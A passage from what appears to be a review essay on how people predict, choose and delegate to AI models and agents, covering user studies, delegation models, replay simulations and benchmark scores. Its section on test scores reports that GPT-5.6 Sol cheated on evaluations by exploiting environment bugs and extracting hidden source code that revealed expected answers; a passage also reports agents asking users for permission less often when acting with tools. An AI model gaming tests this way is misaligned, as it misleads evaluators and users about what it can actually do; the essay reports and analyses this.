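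Three participants sometimes blamed their own instructions for a bad result and rewrote them instead of trying another model. They may often have been right, but people who do this learn little about an agent from its failures.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Someone who tries a model sees a few answers and has to guess how it will do on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. A person who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

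Let $t(x,f)$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of all the questions people give the model that are $x$. The model's performance in use is then

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x,f)$$

An ordinary test uses the same mix of questions for every model, but in practice people give each model the questions they think it can answer, so the mix varies by model.

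Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and no others. Model B also answers every question about multivariable calculus correctly, but none about single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. B is at least as good as A on every question. But A's user soon learns to ask only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers, while B's user assumes B can do all mathematics. If B's user asks about all three subjects equally often, a third of the answers are wrong.

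B's user also gets twice as many right answers as A's if both users ask the same number of arithmetic questions. B is therefore the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The researchers prove that people's choice of questions can reverse the order of any two such models, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

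Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by asking online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its answer to a different question, and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. People did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision.

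They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these judgements, and used it in place of people to evaluate eight models. If $b$ is the predicted belief that the model will answer correctly, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for a question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. Each value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when they think the probability that it is right is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The table shows the averages for four of the eight models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

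| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in the largest models after a short interaction.

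The figures support this less strongly than they seem to. In the last column, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. It implies that people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4 on those questions and 61% in Alpaca. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, so a gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. A user who needs to be 99% sure also wouldn't give a model a question at 62% confidence. The score measures how well people's beliefs match a model's answers, which is not quite the same as how well the model does on the work people give it.

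A language model's success on one task can be a poor guide to how it will do on the next. Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions the players held in a soccer match, then failed on a nearly identical question. Today's models are far more capable but can still have this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but do poorly on a test that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied widely even between prediction tasks from the same dataset, so users have to check a model on the particular task they want it to do.

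### Reacting to errors and delegating decisions

If people judge a model as they would a person, a mistake on an easy job should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 people. Each saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

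The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong hardly affected bids, which averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones (p = 0.161). However, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036).

The bids also suggest that people reacted weakly to the tool's record. Someone indifferent to risk should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so the average bids imply an expected success rate of 54% after one error and 42% after five. The tool had succeeded 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. People may have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted that they could write good instructions. But a difference of 40 percentage points in the tool's record changed the implied chance of success by only 12 points,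 which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

For some tasks, the right choice depends on the user's preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. People also expected GPT-4o to choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI did not predict better.

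The researchers use a simple model to show how this affects delegation. Let $\theta$ be the difference between the best action for a particular user and the best action for the average person, and let $b$ be the difference between the AI's action and that same average. If the user delegates, their loss is $(b-\theta)^2$. The loss they expect is

$$\left(r\,b - (1-\rho)\,\theta\right)^2$$

$r$ is below 1 if they think the AI is closer to the average person than it is, and $\rho$ is above 0 if they think it shares their own preferences. When $r$ and $\rho$ are both one half, the loss they expect is a quarter of the actual loss.

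Suppose such a user would lose 2 by making the decision alone. If they would lose 9 by delegating to an AI but expect to lose 2.25, they decide for themselves and lose 2. If they would lose 4 by delegating to a better AI but expect to lose only 1, they delegate and lose 4, twice as much. As in Vafa and colleagues' example, the better system does more harm because people give it more to do. However, He and colleagues measured only people's predictions, not whether people then delegated too much.

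### What new users expected of two commercial agents

Shome and colleagues also watched 31 people use Operator, an agent from OpenAI, or Manus, a rival. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each did two tasks, which could be planning a holiday, making slides for a talk or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers had chosen tasks the agents could do, and most people completed them reasonably well.

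Participants both underestimated and overestimated the agents. One expected to have to supply the material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research. Others gave an agent only the first step, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. When Operator asked people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me".

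Users also had trouble interpreting failures. Fourteen people hit at least one technical error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without a message, and people blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. These users lacked a basic idea of what the agent was doing, so a better explanation might well have helped them.

Participants rated how usable each agent was on a scale from 0 to 100.

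| Task | Operator | Manus | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Someone who tried both agents on the holiday task and picked their favourite would probably find it the harder of the two to use for slides. Only the difference for slides would remain statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons, and the ratings measure ease of use rather than the quality of the work. People also praised the agents even when a task failed. The study did not ask anyone to choose between the two agents.

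### Trying agents on one's own work

Users can avoid much of the guesswork in choosing an agent by testing several on a job they have already done. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a system that does this for programming. The system extracts from a recorded session what the user wanted, what they accepted as good enough and what prompted each request. A language model then uses this information to play the user in a new session. Resending the user's old messages would not work, because some may complain about mistakes that the new agent didn't make.

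The researchers tested the system with 16 people who used Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each provided a recorded session and predicted how three named agents would rank on it. They then read replays of part of the session with the agents' names hidden, and ranked the agents again. In the replays, each agent received up to three simulated replies.

Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking, and 10 changed their first choice. The numbers would be about the same if the predictions were unrelated to the final rankings. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so about 13 of 16 people would change their ranking by chance. About 10 would change their first choice, given how often participants put each agent first. The sample is too small to rule out a modest connection, but these users clearly couldn't predict their own preferences well.

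The final rankings may not be right either. They show which agent people preferred after reading the replays, but no one measured which agent would have served them best. The two questions also differed slightly, since participants first said which agent they expected to handle the session best and later which they would rather have had. No one ranked the same replays twice, which would have shown how much the rankings vary by chance.

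Twelve participants concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Of the seven Claude Code users, six had expected to prefer Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three Anthropic models in the study, but only three ranked it first afterwards. Choosing a smaller model could save people money, but the replays may have been too limited to reveal a larger model's advantages. The agents worked on a partial copy of the user's files, with no network access and none of the software the project depended on.

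The simulated users weren't entirely convincing. Participants recognised themselves fully in only about half of the simulated replies (49%). They called another 38% a partial match and said that the remaining 13% were unlike them. Five participants found their simulated user too formal or wordy. Three said that it kept insisting on something they would have dropped, such as a live test after the agent had explained that it couldn't run one.

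Kim and colleagues found more serious errors in a separate test with 178 replays of other people's sessions. In 52% of them, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested, and in 33% it asked for something too early. In 21%, it left out a request that still applied. An agent could therefore look good because it handled requests the real user would not have made.

All but one of the 16 participants felt that they had learned something about the agents from the replays, and 14 expected the replays to be useful when they next had to decide how to work with such tools. The researchers did not follow up with the participants, so it is unknown whether they later made better choices.

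### Developers' descriptions and models' own forecasts

Developers publish some information meant to help people choose a model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship model, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Developers also publish accounts of the character and values they want their models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. None of the studies discussed here tested whether reading these accounts helps people choose a model for a task, and Pyo and colleagues don't list them among the influences on their participants' choices.

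An account of a model's values will probably be little help in choosing an agent for most jobs. In Lee and See's terms, it is mainly information about purpose, and a reader would have to infer from it how well the model writes software or plans a trip. If a developer publishes one account for all its models, that account can't help anyone choose between them.

An account of an agent's strategy might be more useful when the choice depends on conduct, such as whether the agent asks before it spends money. But a model may behave differently when carrying out a task than in conversation. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model asked the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Rewording a question without changing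 its meaning changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points.

The same models followed explicit rules almost perfectly. A user who wants an agent to ask before buying anything may therefore get better results by writing that rule into the instructions than by looking for a cautious model.

Developers' published accounts of their models could still correct some false expectations, such as a user's assumption that a model shares their attitude to risk. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between two models whose measured behaviour differs, and letting only half the people read the developers' accounts first.

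Asking the models themselves is not a reliable substitute. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All of them were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The study had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

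### Test scores and the meaning of success

Test scores measure results directly, but they depend on what the testers count as success, so they may not spare the user these inferences. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

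GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
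|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests.

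How a user should count copied answers depends on the job. Someone who needs working software should count them as failures, because a new problem will have no answer to copy. But someone who wants an agent to look for security flaws might see copying as evidence of skill. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in a user's own work may differ from the measured rate.

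Agreement with human judgement can be equally misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But when one relevant feature of a scenario changed, such as whether the user had requested the action, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 cases.

The definition of success matters even when no model cheats. Kim and colleagues also replayed 58 recorded programming sessions with five models. They multiplied the share of the user's goals that a model met by

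$$\frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. A model scores higher if it needs less guidance. The table shows the averages for the 26 sessions that began with a detailed request.

| Model | Goals met | Messages from the simulated user | Adjusted score |
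|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.6% | 8.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.1% | 7.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 63.5% | 7.4 | 78.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.8% | 7.3 | 74.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.1% | 7.7 | 64.3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the most goals but ranks fourth on the adjusted score, while GPT-6 Sol moves from third to first. Neither ranking is certain, because the differences in goals met are small and each model did each session only once. But a user who cares only about the finished program would choose by goals met, while one who has little time to supervise would choose by the adjusted score.

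The best model also depended on how the user worked, much as the best tic-tac-toe agent depended on its opponent. GPT-6 Sol had the highest adjusted score in the 35 sessions where no request depended on something that came up during the work, but it came fourth in the other 23.

In the Pacman experiment, the researchers told participants whether to choose an agent for points or for survival. People choosing a language-model agent have to set the goal themselves, including whether a shortcut counts as finished work and how much of their own time they are willing to spend. If they look at the scores first, they can easily define the goal in whichever way favours the model they already like.
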